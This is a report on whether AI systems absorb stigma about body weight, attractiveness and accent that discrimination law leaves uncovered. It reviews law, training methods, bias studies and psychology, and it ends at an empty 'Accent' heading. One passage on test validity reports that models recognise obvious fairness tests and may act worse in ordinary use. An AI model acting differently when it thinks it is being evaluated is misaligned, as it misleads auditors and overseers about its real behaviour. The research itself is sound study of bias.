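# Whether AI systems learn stigma about weight, looks and accent that discrimination law does not cover

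## What stigma is and which groups the law leaves out

People judge one another by body weight, facial attractiveness and accent, and these judgments affect who gets a job, who gets a flat and how patient a doctor is. Psychologists and sociologists study them as forms of stigma. Discrimination law developed mostly to address other traits, such as race, sex and religion, and in most places it covers weight, looks and accent partly or not at all.

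Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now screen job applicants, describe photographs, transcribe speech and advise people about other people. Companies build them from text, images, recordings and ratings that humans produced, so the systems may learn human stigma. Companies test for unfair treatment and try to remove it through training, but they tend to check only the groups listed in discrimination law. Stigma against other groups could therefore go unnoticed and remain in the systems. Finding out whether it does requires a working definition of stigma, some knowledge of which groups the law leaves out, and an outline of how a model learns from people.

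### What counts as stigma

Modern research on stigma starts with the sociologist Erving Goffman's 1963 book *Stigma*. His definition involves a mark that people find socially undesirable, a group that stigmatises and a group that bears the mark. The medical review *Stigma and Endometriosis* summarises stigma as reducing the bearer to "a tainted, discounted person".

By the end of the century critics were complaining that the concept had become vague and too focused on individuals. Link and Phelan responded in *Conceptualizing Stigma* (2001) by defining stigma as labelling, stereotyping, separation, status loss and discrimination that occur together, where the people doing the labelling have power over the people they label. For example, a recruiter might sort applicants into fat and thin, assume that the fat ones lack discipline, think of them as a different sort of person and hire somebody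 else. The applicants may think badly of recruiters too, but they can't take away a recruiter's job, so on this definition recruiters bear no stigma.

The power condition matters a good deal for software because a screening model that marks down every heavy applicant to a large employer can harm many more people than one person with a low opinion of fat people. In this report, stigma means a shared negative judgment attached to a trait, which leads to stereotyping, loss of standing and worse treatment. A model that accurately describes a stereotype to a student who asks about it has not yet treated anyone worse.

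How many such traits are there? In 2018 the psychologist John Pachankis and colleagues published a catalogue of 93 stigmatised conditions, some of them medical and some not. They scored the conditions on six features, which *Out of the silos*, a review of health-related stigma, traces to earlier work by Jones and colleagues. *Understanding stigma consciousness*, a study that uses the catalogue, defines the six as follows:

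- concealability: how visible the stigma is to others
- origin: how far people see it as accidental or as deliberately caused
- course: how far people see it as stable over time
- disruptiveness: how far people think it interferes with social interaction
- aesthetics: how unappealing people find it
- peril: how dangerous people think it is

Most research on these six features has looked at concealability, which is probably also the most useful one for thinking about AI. A written job application hides the applicant's weight, face and accent unless the applicant mentions them, but a photograph or recorded interview can reveal them. So the same person can face stigma from a model that takes images or sound but not from one that only reads a CV.

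US federal employment law protects some stigmatized groups but not others that stigma researchers class with them. In a later chapter on kinds of stigma, Pachankis and Wang sort stigmas by social function. They put sexual and gender minority identities, polyamory and political beliefs outside the mainstream in one category. They put physical disability and overweight in another, where stigma serves to keep people away from anything that looks like disease, even if it isn't contagious. The law covers sexual orientation and disability. It doesn't list polyamory or overweight, and it gives private-sector workers no general protection for their politics.

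### Two ways to break discrimination law

A protected class is a trait on the basis of which a given law forbids unequal treatment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, lists the main ones in *Hiring Practices That Have a Negative Effect on Certain Applicants*: race, color, religion, sex (which includes pregnancy, sexual orientation and transgender status), national origin, disability, and age (40 or older). An unprotected group is a group of people who share a trait that the law in a given place does not name.

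An archived EEOC fact sheet on employment tests describes two ways an employer can break discrimination law. In disparate treatment, the employer intentionally uses a test to keep out people of a certain race or sex. Disparate impact can occur without intent, when the employer gives everyone the same test, the test screens out a much larger share of one protected group than of others, and the employer can't justify it by the needs of the job.

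Height and weight rules are a standard example of the second kind. Women are on average shorter and lighter than men, so a minimum height or weight for a job excludes more women. The agency's manual on *Height and Weight Requirements* explains this using *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 Supreme Court case. The agency's *Pre-Employment Inquiries and Height & Weight* therefore advises employers not to ask about either unless the job requires it.

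Federal law can restrict a weight rule because of its effect on women or another protected group, but it does not protect heavy people as such. Suppose a hiring model takes ten points off every heavy applicant, and heavy people are equally common among men and women, in every race and at every age. The model would produce no disparate impact, however many heavy people it turned away. In reality, weight differs between these groups, so some claims could succeed. The claimant would still have to claim discrimination as a woman, for example, and an employer who evened out the effect between the sexes could go on penalising weight.

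Disparate impact is also losing official support in the United States. By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines on it, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Workers could still sue without the guidelines because the rule is in the federal statute. Laws that require audits of AI hiring tools use the same idea and the same short lists of groups.

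### Weight and height

The New York City Council's *Policy Brief on Weight Based Discrimination* (2021) states that "there is no federal law that protects individuals against weight-based discrimination," and this is still true. The only legal protection comes from one state statute, one state court and a few cities.

The Michigan Legislature's *Elliott-Larsen Civil Rights Act* (1976), in force since 31 March 1977, bars employers from refusing to hire, dismissing or otherwise discriminating against someone because of height or weight. It lists both traits in the same sentence as race, religion and sex. The legislature added sexual orientation and gender identity to that sentence through an amendment that took effect on 13 February 2024, almost 47 years after the protection for weight. That order does not seem to follow from a general theory of which traits deserve protection.

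People seem to use the Michigan law rarely. A fact sheet from the Harvard School of Public Health (2022) examined 29 publicly available complaints of weight discrimination from 2018 and 2019. In nine of them (31%), body size was the only ground, and in the rest the person also alleged discrimination on another protected ground. The fact sheet argues for a similar law in Massachusetts and presents the low numbers as reassurance that such laws do not lead to a flood of complaints. The numbers could equally be low because few people know about the law or because claims are hard to prove.

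In Washington State, a 2019 court decision extended existing disability protections to weight. OnLabor's *Weight Discrimination Is Still Legal in Massachusetts* calls the decision a landmark. This is why some sources call Michigan the only state with protection and others count two.

New York City added height and weight to its Human Rights Law in 2023. Mayor Eric Adams signed the change on 26 May, and it took effect on 26 November according to the New York City Council (2023), though lawyers at the firm Littler had expected 22 November. It covers employment, housing and public accommodations, which include hospitals, gyms, restaurants and theatres. The NYC Commission on Human Rights says in *Height and Weight Discrimination Is Prohibited in New York City* (2023) that it could now be illegal to turn a customer away for their size, or to hire only people of a certain body size for public-facing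 jobs. Landlords get no exemptions, but employers get a few narrow ones. For instance, according to *NYC Enacts Height and Weight Anti-Discrimination Ordinance* (Gomez-Sanchez and Kim, 2023), an employer may consider size where another law requires it, or where the commission has identified a kind of job that a person's height or weight could prevent them from doing.

The UConn Rudd Center's *Adding Body Size to Connecticut's Civil Rights Law* (2024) lists six more cities with such laws: San Francisco, Santa Cruz, Washington D.C., Urbana, Binghamton and Madison. It also reports that up to two thirds of US adults support adding weight to state civil rights law.

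In 2013 a New Jersey judge ruled that an Atlantic City casino could regulate the weight of its cocktail waitresses, the "Borgata Babes", because the state had not clearly outlawed weight discrimination. *Yes, You Can Still Be Fired for Being Fat*, on the New York State Senate's site, describes the case and notes that more than half of US states protect people who smoke in their own time. In February 2024 the New Jersey Senate voted 22 to 14 for a bill, *S 1602* (2024) in the Open States database, that would have added height and weight to the state's Law Against Discrimination, but the Assembly never voted on it.

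The bill came back in the next session as *Senate, No. 1631* (2026). It would make it unlawful for employers, unions and businesses open to the public to discriminate by height or weight. Employers and unions would be exempt where size is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning that the job really depends on it. The Senate passed this version too, by 24 votes to 14 according to Cole Schotz's *NJ Bill Would Ban Height, Weight Discrimination*, and it reached the Assembly on 24 February 2026. LegiScan's *NJ A4563* (2026) shows the Assembly's own copy still waiting in the Judiciary Committee at the start of September, and no later action has come to light. The 2024 bill stopped in the same committee. A comparable Massachusetts proposal, *An Act prohibiting body size discrimination* (2025), also went to a judiciary committee.

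### Looks

Hardly any American law mentions attractiveness. Several of the cities above come closest because their laws use broader terms than "weight". Washington D.C. bans discrimination on "personal appearance", according to EHS Today's *How New York's Height and Weight Discrimination Law Works*. Madison, Wisconsin protects "physical appearance", according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *Current Trends in Combating Weight Discrimination in the Workplace*. New York City's amendment covers a short man or a heavy woman, but not someone an interviewer finds ugly for other reasons.

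In November 2001, the French parliament added physical appearance (*apparence physique*) to the grounds on which an employer may not reject, punish or dismiss someone. Both the Labour Code (article L1132-1) and the Penal Code list it, so discrimination based on looks can be a crime as well as a workplace dispute. The phrase is broad enough to cover body size as well as the face.

The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 protects a closed list of nine characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Appearance is not on the list. The closest provision treats severe disfigurement as a disability but excludes tattoos and piercings. A British employer who rejects a candidate because of severe facial burns therefore risks a claim, but one who prefers a handsome candidate to a plain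 one does not, unless looks were a proxy for a protected characteristic such as age or sex. The Act therefore does not cover most of what psychologists study as attractiveness.

### Accent

Accent is the most protected of the three traits in the United States. Federal employment law does not list it as a separate class but covers it through national origin. The EEOC (2016) guidance on national origin discrimination covers both the place a person comes from and the ethnic group a person belongs to, and an accent can be a sign of either. The agency still links accent to national origin under its present leadership. Mondaq's *EEOC Updates Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* reports that a one-page document the EEOC issued on 19 November 2025 names accent in its definition of national origin discrimination.

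An employer may not base a decision on a foreign accent "unless the accent seriously interferes with the employee's job performance", according to an archived EEOC page. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *What protections do Commerce employees and job applicants have*, a question-and-answer page for federal staff, says "materially" instead of "seriously" and tells managers to distinguish an accent that is merely discernible from one that interferes with communication the job needs. Under that test, a hospital could turn down a telephone triage nurse whom callers can't understand, but not a laboratory technician because the interviewer noticed a Polish accent. Federal law has no comparable rule or exception for weight.

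Protection based on national origin also has a large gap for anyone studying speech technology. National origin means origin in a country, a former country, or a place with close ties to an ethnic group, such as Kurdistan. The law firm Warner Norcross + Judd, in *EEOC's New Q&A Guidelines Help Define National Origin Discrimination for Employers*, reads this to mean that a person must trace their origin to somewhere outside the United States. That now looks too strong as a general statement, since the EEOC also pursues discrimination against Americans as such, the subject of Ogletree Deakins' *Workplace Language Rules and the EEOC's Renewed Focus*, from October 2026. But regional accents are still left out, because a manager who prefers a Boston voice to an Appalachian one is choosing between two Americans, and national origin doesn't distinguish them. A speaker whose dialect is associated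 with an ethnic group, as African American English is, may be able to argue race discrimination, but a white speaker from rural Kentucky generally can't.

British law is similar. The Equality Act's definition of race includes nationality and ethnic or national origins, so someone treated worse because of a foreign accent can bring a race discrimination claim. But a Birmingham or working-class accent does not clearly fall under any of the Act's protected characteristics.

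Whether a trait is unprotected therefore depends on the place and the time. An employer who rejects an applicant for being heavy breaks a specific ban in Detroit but, for now, none in Newark, although both cities are under the same federal law. Someone rejected for a plain face has some legal protection in Paris and very little in London. Protection for accent varies even within one country, depending on where the speaker learned to talk. A developer who sells one model everywhere has to choose which groups to check, and a list taken from any single statute will leave out people whom another statute protects.

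### How a model takes in human judgments

A language model is a very large set of numbers that developers first adjust by running the model over an enormous quantity of human-written text, a stage called pretraining. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Formally, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where xₜ is the token at position t. This formula does not distinguish knowledge from prejudice. If writers put "lazy" after "the fat man was" more often than after "the thin man was", a model that predicts their text well will also give "lazy" a higher probability after "the fat man was". Models that learn from captioned pictures or transcribed recordings, including multimodal models (language models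 that also take images or sound as input), similarly depend on what people chose to write in the captions and whose voices they recorded.

A pretrained model continues text but does not necessarily give useful answers. In the second stage, preference training, developers collect pairs of answers to the same request and ask people which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. A common method sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so the chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when A leads by two points. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The raters follow written guidelines, and in many projects other AI models that follow written rules now do part of the rating. Human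 judgment therefore enters a second time, through the guidelines and the raters' own tastes. If the guidelines copy the legal list, raters have a clear reason to mark down an answer that insults an applicant's religion. When an answer quietly assumes that a fat applicant has no self-control, such guidelines leave raters to rely on general instructions about respect and fairness and their own views of fat people.

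## Three answers to the question and where they part

There are three main answers to whether AI systems learn and keep stigma against groups that discrimination law does not protect. The *gap answer* is that models learn the stigma from human data, and safety work aimed at protected groups doesn't remove it. The *carry-over answer* is that training a model to be fair to some groups makes it fairer to others too, and that much of the reported bias comes from old models and badly designed tests. The *legal-limit answer* is about what developers should do, which is to address bias only against the groups the law protects, whatever their models have learned about everyone else.

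### The gap answer

On this view, models learn stigma during pretraining, and preference training removes only the stigma that raters penalize, whether on their own judgment or under their guidelines. If a company then tests for bias only by race, sex and religion, a model that rates heavy applicants lower can still pass.

Gulati, Lepri and Oliver (2024) make this case for looks in *Lookism*. They define lookism as preferential treatment based on physical appearance and point out that research on bias in computer vision has concentrated on gender, race and age. Vision models typically learn from labels that people attach to images. People tend to credit good-looking faces with unrelated virtues such as intelligence, which psychologists call the halo effect, so a model trained on their labels can learn to do the same.

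In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to programs that generate faces from text descriptions. They report that a newer version of one such program, Stable Diffusion, produces a narrower range of looks than an older version, even though its developers reportedly curated the data better. If that holds more widely, waiting for better models won't fix the problem.

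The main source on stigma in general is *SocialStigmaQA* (Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues, 2023), which criticizes most bias audits for covering only protected traits such as race and gender. Its own test puts each of the 93 conditions in the Pachankis catalogue into everyday questions, such as whether to hire someone or renew their lease. The two models tested showed less bias on stigmas that refer directly to race or gender than on others, as the gap answer predicts.

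The comparison is rough, though, because the conditions with the most biased answers included sex offending and drug dealing, which might give a landlord or employer real grounds for concern. They also included HIV, which US disability law generally covers. Comparing race with weight would show more about the effect of legal protection than comparing race with drug dealing.

Research on dialect adds that a group can be on the list and still go unprotected. Race is on every list, but a model may react to the way someone writes even when the text never mentions race. Researchers call bias overt when it follows a group's name and covert when it follows a signal such as dialect. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that models respond more kindly when a group is named than when it is signaled indirectly, according to a summary by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*.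 Training may therefore teach a model to be careful around the word "Black" without changing how it treats African American English.

### The carry-over answer

A model that learns to ignore a student's sex when it grades a proof might learn to ignore only sex, or it might learn to ignore anything irrelevant to the proof, including the student's weight.

Some developers rely on this kind of generalisation. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They argue that good judgment plus a few well-explained rules "tends to generalize better" than unexplained rules, and that training on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model. One value they want Claude to weigh is the equal and fair treatment of all individuals, and they do not list specific groups. Fortune (2026) describes this as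 a move away from simple principles such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. None of this is specifically about weight, looks or accent, but the carry-over answer applies the same reasoning to them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for ChatGPT, contains both a general test and a list. The general test, in its fairness rule, is that the model should consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details. The list, in the next sentence, is that it should not discriminate on "demographic details or protected traits". A rater applying the general test would mark down an answer that penalises a fat job applicant, but a rater applying the list might not. Weight also comes up in the section on mental health, where the model is meant to avoid stigmatising users and one example is a user who hates being fat.

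Some experimental evidence supports this too. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reduce bias using examples about gender alone and found less bias on other traits as well. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) suggests this may happen because models have general knowledge of what bias is, which developers can strengthen for many groups at once.

The carry-over answer also includes a criticism of the tests. When a test makes a model choose between two identical applications, the choice may depend only on which came first. Vohra and Ravikiran found that five current models favoured the first-listed candidate about as much as they favoured any race or gender. Relying on old models is another problem. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on hiring, and only the one from 2023 favoured applicants with typically white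 names.

Someone could think the tests are poor and still doubt that fairness training reduces bias against fat people. The hiring result also fits the gap answer quite well, since race and gender are the traits developers are most likely to have worked on.

### The legal-limit answer

One can build this three-part argument from debates over employment law, though it is not really a position that anyone has set out for AI.

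One argument is that weight, looks and accent are sometimes relevant to a decision, whereas race almost never affects whether someone can do a job. A doctor needs a patient's weight to set some drug doses, a film director casts partly on looks, and a call centre needs staff whom callers can understand. A model that always ignored all three would give worse advice. Researchers who argue that there is a gap concede some of this. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that studies linking attractiveness to health have raised doubts about whether lookism is a bias, and Nagireddy and colleagues note that local law may forbid hiring certain drug users.

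The answers also differ on enforcement, because a list of stigmas that goes beyond the law has no obvious end. Nagireddy and colleagues needed 10,360 prompts to test 93 stigmas one at a time. People often bear more than one stigma, and testing all 4,278 pairs with the same templates and prompt styles would take about 475,000 prompts. A large company could afford that but would struggle to interpret the results. If a developer ran 93 independent checks on a perfectly fair model at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, it should expect four or five false alarms.

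New Jersey Monitor's *Senate panel advances bill to ban discrimination on height, weight* (2024) reports that businesses similarly feared New Jersey's bill would lead to frivolous lawsuits. The bill's sponsor, Senator Andrew Zwicker, replied that weight accounts for only 1.5% of worker discrimination complaints in Michigan.

The last part of the argument is that legislators should decide which traits to protect, because voters can remove them if they choose the wrong ones. The New Jersey Senate has twice voted to make weight a protected trait, but the Assembly has not. If an AI company trained its hiring model to treat weight as protected, it would in effect settle the question for every New Jersey employer that used the model. On this view, an employer who may lawfully consider a trait should be able to buy software that considers it.

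Existing rules for models use the legal list as a minimum. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude not to facilitate "illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics" against users, even if the business deploying it asks for that. Claude is also expected to value fair treatment more broadly. Under the legal-limit answer, the legal list would instead be the maximum. People who hold this view can accept everything the gap answer claims about what models have learned, because they disagree only about whether developers should do anything about it.

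### Is the stigma in current models?

A paired test is the most direct way to find out. It submits two cases alike in everything but one trait and compares the decisions. The gap answer gains support if several current models treat the heavier, plainer or differently accented person worse in such tests. Finding no bias is only weak evidence against it unless the test has been shown to be sensitive enough to detect a difference. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method's sensitivity by planting artificial differences of known size and seeing whether it recovered them.

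A finding of no bias would fit the carry-over answer but wouldn't prove it, because a model might treat fat people fairly if it never learned the stigma or if its developer trained it directly against weight bias. For the legal-limit answer, the finding affects only how much is at stake, since a developer who stops at the legal list does little harm if the stigma isn't there.

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that stigmatising language in medical notes shifted the decisions of nine leading models. Obesity was one of the four conditions it covered. This is good evidence that current models pick up stigma from the text they are given, but weaker evidence that they have stigma of their own, because the study varied the wording of the notes and not the patient's weight.

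### Does fairness training reach groups nobody named?

The ideal experiment would measure the same model before and after training. Suppose a model initially picks a thin applicant over an otherwise identical fat one 60 times in 100, and a white applicant over an otherwise identical Black one equally often. Its developers then train it on examples about race alone, and the race figure falls to 50, the score of a fair model. If the weight figure also falls to around 50, the carry-over answer is right about that model. If it stays at 60, the gap answer is right. If it rises to 65, the bias is worse than the gap answer implies.

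All three outcomes remain possible. Raj and colleagues reported a positive result, but Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) found in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* that reducing one kind of bias often increased another. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), one method of asking a model to be fair left bias about physical appearance roughly unchanged, and another reduced it. The experiments by Raj and colleagues on carry-over used one small model. Chand and colleagues also used small models, and they didn't test weight, looks or accent.

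Commercial products are hard to use as evidence because companies rarely publish their full training data. An outsider who finds that a chatbot treats fat applicants fairly can't tell whether fairness about race carried over to weight or the company added examples about weight. Models with open training data are much better for answering this question.

The legal-limit answer would be harder to defend if fairness training carried over strongly to groups it doesn't name. A developer who trained only on the legal list would then also change how the model treated everyone else, so it couldn't confine the effect to that list. If the training affects only the groups it names, the developer can choose where to stop.

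### Do the tests measure what they claim to measure?

Suppose researchers repeat a test that found bias against fat applicants, but shuffle the order of the candidates and let the model call a tie. If the bias disappears, the carry-over answer was right that the test had produced it. If the bias remains, the result is much better evidence for the gap answer than a forced choice. Control questions also help separate bias from the effects of the test. When Nagireddy and colleagues asked their questions without mentioning any stigma, the models sometimes gave the unfavourable answer anyway.

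Tests can also miss real bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what an obvious fairness test was for, the models nearly always answered correctly. A model that behaves well because the prompt looks like a test may behave worse in ordinary use. Bias against a group that appeared only in disguised tests would therefore support the gap answer and cast doubt on many of the reassuring results that the carry-over answer relies on. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some of their tests and still found no clear bias by race, but their only signal of race was the applicant's name, and they warn that the result may not extend to dialect or photographs.

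If nobody can build reliable tests for traits that discrimination law does not cover, the legal-limit argument that a longer list is unenforceable becomes stronger. However, noisy tests would also make the existing legal list harder to enforce.

### Which differences in treatment are unjust?

Evidence can narrow this question without settling it. If a model that screens firefighter applicants prefers thinner ones, researchers could add a fitness test result to every file. If the model then treats heavy and thin applicants alike when their results match, it was probably using weight as a rough guide to fitness, and there is some case for the legal-limit answer. If it still rejects heavy applicants who passed, relevance to the job no longer explains the difference, and the objection behind the gap answer is much harder to dismiss.

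The carry-over answer must also address this, because a model can extend equal treatment to cases where people need different treatment. A model that recommended the same dose of a weight-dependent drug to every patient would put some of them in danger. Good carry-over means that the model drops unjust differences in treatment and keeps useful ones, so a finding that it had dropped both would count against the answer.

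No experiment can show whether a developer has a mandate to go beyond the law. That depends partly on how one interprets the lack of legal protection. A legislature that has debated protection for weight and voted it down has made a decision, whereas one that has never discussed attractiveness may not have thought about it.

### Different answers for different traits

A person can give different answers for weight, looks and accent. They might accept the gap answer for looks in image generators, because raters may prefer the prettier picture and have no guideline against choosing it. They might accept the carry-over answer for weight in chatbots, because many people have written against fat-shaming and a model can generalise from that writing. For accent they might even accept the legal-limit answer, since US law already covers foreign accents, though that would leave out the Appalachian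 speaker.

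## How people judge weight, looks and accent

A model can learn a stigma from human data only if people hold it and show it in what they write, say or rate. Psychologists and economists have measured judgments about weight, looks and accent for decades, and have found that people judge others on all three. The evidence that these judgments hurt people's job prospects is clearer for some traits than for others, and people admit to some of the judgments more freely.

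### Weight

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), a sorting task on a computer, is the most widely used measure of judgments that people may not admit to. In the weight version, pictures of fat and thin bodies appear one at a time, mixed with good words such as "joyful" and bad words such as "poison", and the person sorts each item by pressing one of two keys. In one round, one key is for thin bodies and good words, and the other is for fat bodies and bad words. In another round, the pairings are reversed. Someone who associates fatness with badness will usually sort faster when fat bodies and bad words share a key.

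The score, D, is the difference between the person's average times in the two rounds divided by the standard deviation of their times. For example, someone who averages 700 milliseconds in the thin-good round and 850 in the fat-good round, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 0.5. A score of zero means the pairing made no difference.

Researchers still disagree about how stable one person's score is and how well it predicts that person's behavior. Averages over large groups are much more stable, and they are more relevant here because a model learns from large groups of people.

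Charlesworth and Banaji (2022), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*, analysed 7.1 million reaction-time tests that US volunteers took on the Project Implicit website between 2007 and 2020. About a million of these tests were on weight. The volunteers also stated their preference on a scale from −3 (strongly prefer fat people) to +3 (strongly prefer thin people), with 0 for no preference. Psychologists call the reaction-time score implicit bias and the stated preference explicit bias. The table compares weight with race and sexuality. Its last column comes from Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*.

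| Topic | Change in implicit bias, 2007–2020 | Change in explicit bias, 2007–2020 | Explicit bias at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −1% (from 2010) | −31% | 0.65 |
| Race | −26% | −98% | −0.01 |
| Sexuality | −65% | −75% | 0.08 |

Americans who took these tests largely stopped stating a preference based on race or sexuality, but they still stated one for thin people. Their reaction times on weight hardly changed.

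Implicit weight bias appears to have stayed flat between 2010 and 2024. With the same pictures throughout, the test score was about 0.47 in 2010 and 0.48 in 2024. Some papers in the series report a rise over longer periods. The first instalment of *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* found that the bias moved away from neutral between 2007 and 2016, and the 2026 paper gives a 13% increase between 2007 and 2024. But both periods include April 2010, when Project Implicit switched the test's pictures from faces to body silhouettes.

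The 2026 paper adds 2.5 million respondents from 2021 to 2024, when bias rose on all seven topics studied. Charlesworth and colleagues describe the increase in weight bias as one of the slower ones because they measure it in percentages. Explicit weight bias rose by 11% and explicit race bias by 79%, but race bias started very close to zero. In points on the scale, weight bias rose by 0.07 and race bias by 0.03, and no topic had a larger increase than weight. Younger respondents drove much of the increase in explicit weight bias, which rose by 31% among them and 2% among older respondents.

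These volunteers are not a random sample of Americans. About two thirds are women, most are white and college-educated, and many take the test as an assignment for school or work. The researchers reweighted each year's data to keep the mix of people constant, so the trends over time are more reliable than the average scores in any one year.

There is also some evidence that public talk about weight affects the bias. *Variability Across Time in Implicit Weight-Related Bias* analyzed 259,613 tests taken by women from 2004 to 2018 and found lower bias after celebrities made news by being positive about their bodies. Earlier work by the same team found higher bias after the media shamed a celebrity for being fat.

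### Does weight cost people jobs?

Hiring experiments disagree. In a Polish experiment by the sociologist Martyna Krogulec-Łęska, participants compared candidates who differed in body shape but had the same education, qualifications and work history. Science in Poland's *Slim candidates win out in hiring decisions, even with identical qualifications* reports that 82.1% picked the slim woman for a management job and 80.6% the slim man, but gives no sample size. Comparisons like this can make a weak preference look strong, because the result would be 100% even if every participant preferred the slim candidate only very slightly.

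*An Experimental Investigation of Weight Bias in Employment Assessments* (2024) avoided this by showing each participant only one applicant. The participants, who regularly recruited people at work, rated a mock LinkedIn-style profile for a marketing manager job. The researchers had edited some of the photos to make the same person look overweight. Participants didn't rate the heavier version worse or apply the usual stereotypes to it. That could mean recruiters now care less about weight, or that they behave well when they know a researcher is collecting their ratings.

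Field experiments avoid the second problem because the employers don't know they are taking part. In a study published in 2009, the economist Dan-Olof Rooth sent pairs of fictitious applications to real job openings in Sweden, with one facial photo in each pair altered to make the applicant look obese. Employers invited the applicants who looked obese to interview less often, by six percentage points for men and eight for women. For men, the gap seemed to come from how attractive the face was and not from weight itself, so the two stigmas are hard to separate in a photograph.

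Surveys that follow people over time have a different problem, because losing a job can also make people gain weight. Anushiya Vijayasivajie, Pundarik Mukhopadhaya and Chris Heaton tried to address this using an Australian household survey, in a study that Dolan (2026) describes in *Excess body mass does not inherently reduce employment chances in Australia*. The data, collected between 2006 and 2019, included 76,307 observations of up to 10,233 people aged 25 to 54. In a simple model, heavier people were slightly less likely to have a job. The link disappeared in a second model that accounted for people's employment history, allowed for unemployment causing weight gain and removed fixed differences between people.

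This is good evidence that simple comparisons exaggerate the penalty, but it doesn't show that employers treat heavy people fairly. If an employer turned a woman down for her weight five years ago, her employment history already reflects part of the harm, so a model that adjusts for that history will understate it. People who were heavy throughout the survey also add little to such a model's estimate, which depends mostly on people whose weight changed. Mukhopadhaya said that discrimination in Australia could not be ruled out.

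New weight-loss drugs let researchers study people whose weight changes a lot. Diamond (2026), in *GLP-1–Induced Weight Loss and the Female Obesity Penalty*, compared 242 American women who started a GLP-1 drug, the class that includes semaglutide, with 850 who wanted one but hadn't started. She matched the groups on whether they had a job and a partner, and used statistical weighting to make them alike in body weight, health, income and mood. She then tracked how the lives of the women in the two groups diverged.

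Among women without a job at the start, employment rose by 13 percentage points more than in the comparison group, and by 27 points more after a year and a half or longer. Women who already had jobs did not work longer hours or move to new employers more often. Single women became much more likely to marry or move in with someone, while existing couples stayed together at the same rate as before. Diamond attributes this to weight counting most when someone forms a first impression, and less with a boss or husband who already knows the woman. Employers also use screening software at that first stage.

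The employment result is uncertain. It rests on roughly 70 treated women, because 72% of the sample already had jobs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 43 points. When Diamond randomly reassigned which women counted as treated, an effect this large came up about 5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the relationship result. After the same length of time, the women without jobs also became 14 points less likely to report that their health limited their work. Part of the employment gain may therefore have come because they were able to do more, rather than because employers treated them better.

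*The Labor Market Impacts of GLP-1s* (Daysal, Fredrickson and colleagues, 2026) compared early users in Denmark with similar patients who started four years later. Early users took 17.3% less long-term sick leave, but there was no significant effect on employment or income. This may not conflict with Diamond's study, where the employment effect also becomes small and insignificant when women with and without jobs are pooled.

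The evidence that people dislike fat people is very strong, and the evidence that fat people lose work because of it is moderate. Fat applicants, especially women, probably face a penalty in hiring, but nobody has a reliable figure for its size.

### Looks

Karen Dion, Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Walster published the best-known experiment on the halo effect, *What Is Beautiful Is Good*, in 1972. They gave 60 students photographs of an attractive person, an average-looking one and an unattractive one, and asked them to rate each person's personality and guess how that person's life would go. On a combined score for desirable personality traits, the attractive people averaged about 65 and the unattractive ones about 56. The students also expected good-looking people to have better jobs and happier marriages, but not to be better parents.

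Good looks improve impressions of some traits more than others. Alice Eagly and colleagues pooled 76 studies in 1991 and found that looks had a large effect on how socially skilled people seemed, a smaller effect on how intelligent they seemed, and almost no effect on judgments of their integrity or concern for others.

Comparing photographs of different people is unreliable because a handsome man may also be younger, better dressed or smiling. In 2024, Aditya Gulati and five colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI beauty filter to make a more attractive version of each person's photograph. They used 462 people, which gave 924 images, and 2,748 participants rated the images without seeing both versions of the same face. Participants rated the filtered versions as more attractive, and also as more intelligent and trustworthy. This is unusually clean evidence that the face alone can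 change the judgment, though the trustworthiness result fits poorly with the 1991 finding on integrity. In the 2025 doctoral thesis *Judging Books by Their Cover*, Gulati calls this the largest study of its kind and looks for the same effect in multimodal models.

Good-looking people also tend to earn more. Daniel Hamermesh and Jeff Biddle used three household surveys from the United States and Canada in which interviewers had rated each person's looks on a five-point scale. They reported in 1994 that plain people earned 5 to 10% less than average-looking people with similar education and experience. Good-looking people earned more than average, by a slightly smaller margin. The effect was at least as large for men as for women and mostly didn't depend on occupation, so it is hard to explain entirely by customers preferring attractive sales staff. However, the interviewers met people in person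 and could see signs of money, such as a good haircut, which may have raised some of their ratings.

Hiring experiments don't have this problem. In 2003 Megumi Hosoda and colleagues combined experiments on looks and job-related decisions, and found that professionals and students were equally biased in favour of attractive people. The average effect was d = 0.37, meaning that the average ratings of attractive and unattractive people differed by 0.37 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen attractive candidate would outscore a randomly chosen unattractive one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% in a fair process.

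Real employers behave similarly. Florencia López Bóo and colleagues sent fictitious CVs with attractive or unattractive photographs to job openings in Buenos Aires. They reported in 2013 that the attractive applicants got 36% more responses.

### Accent

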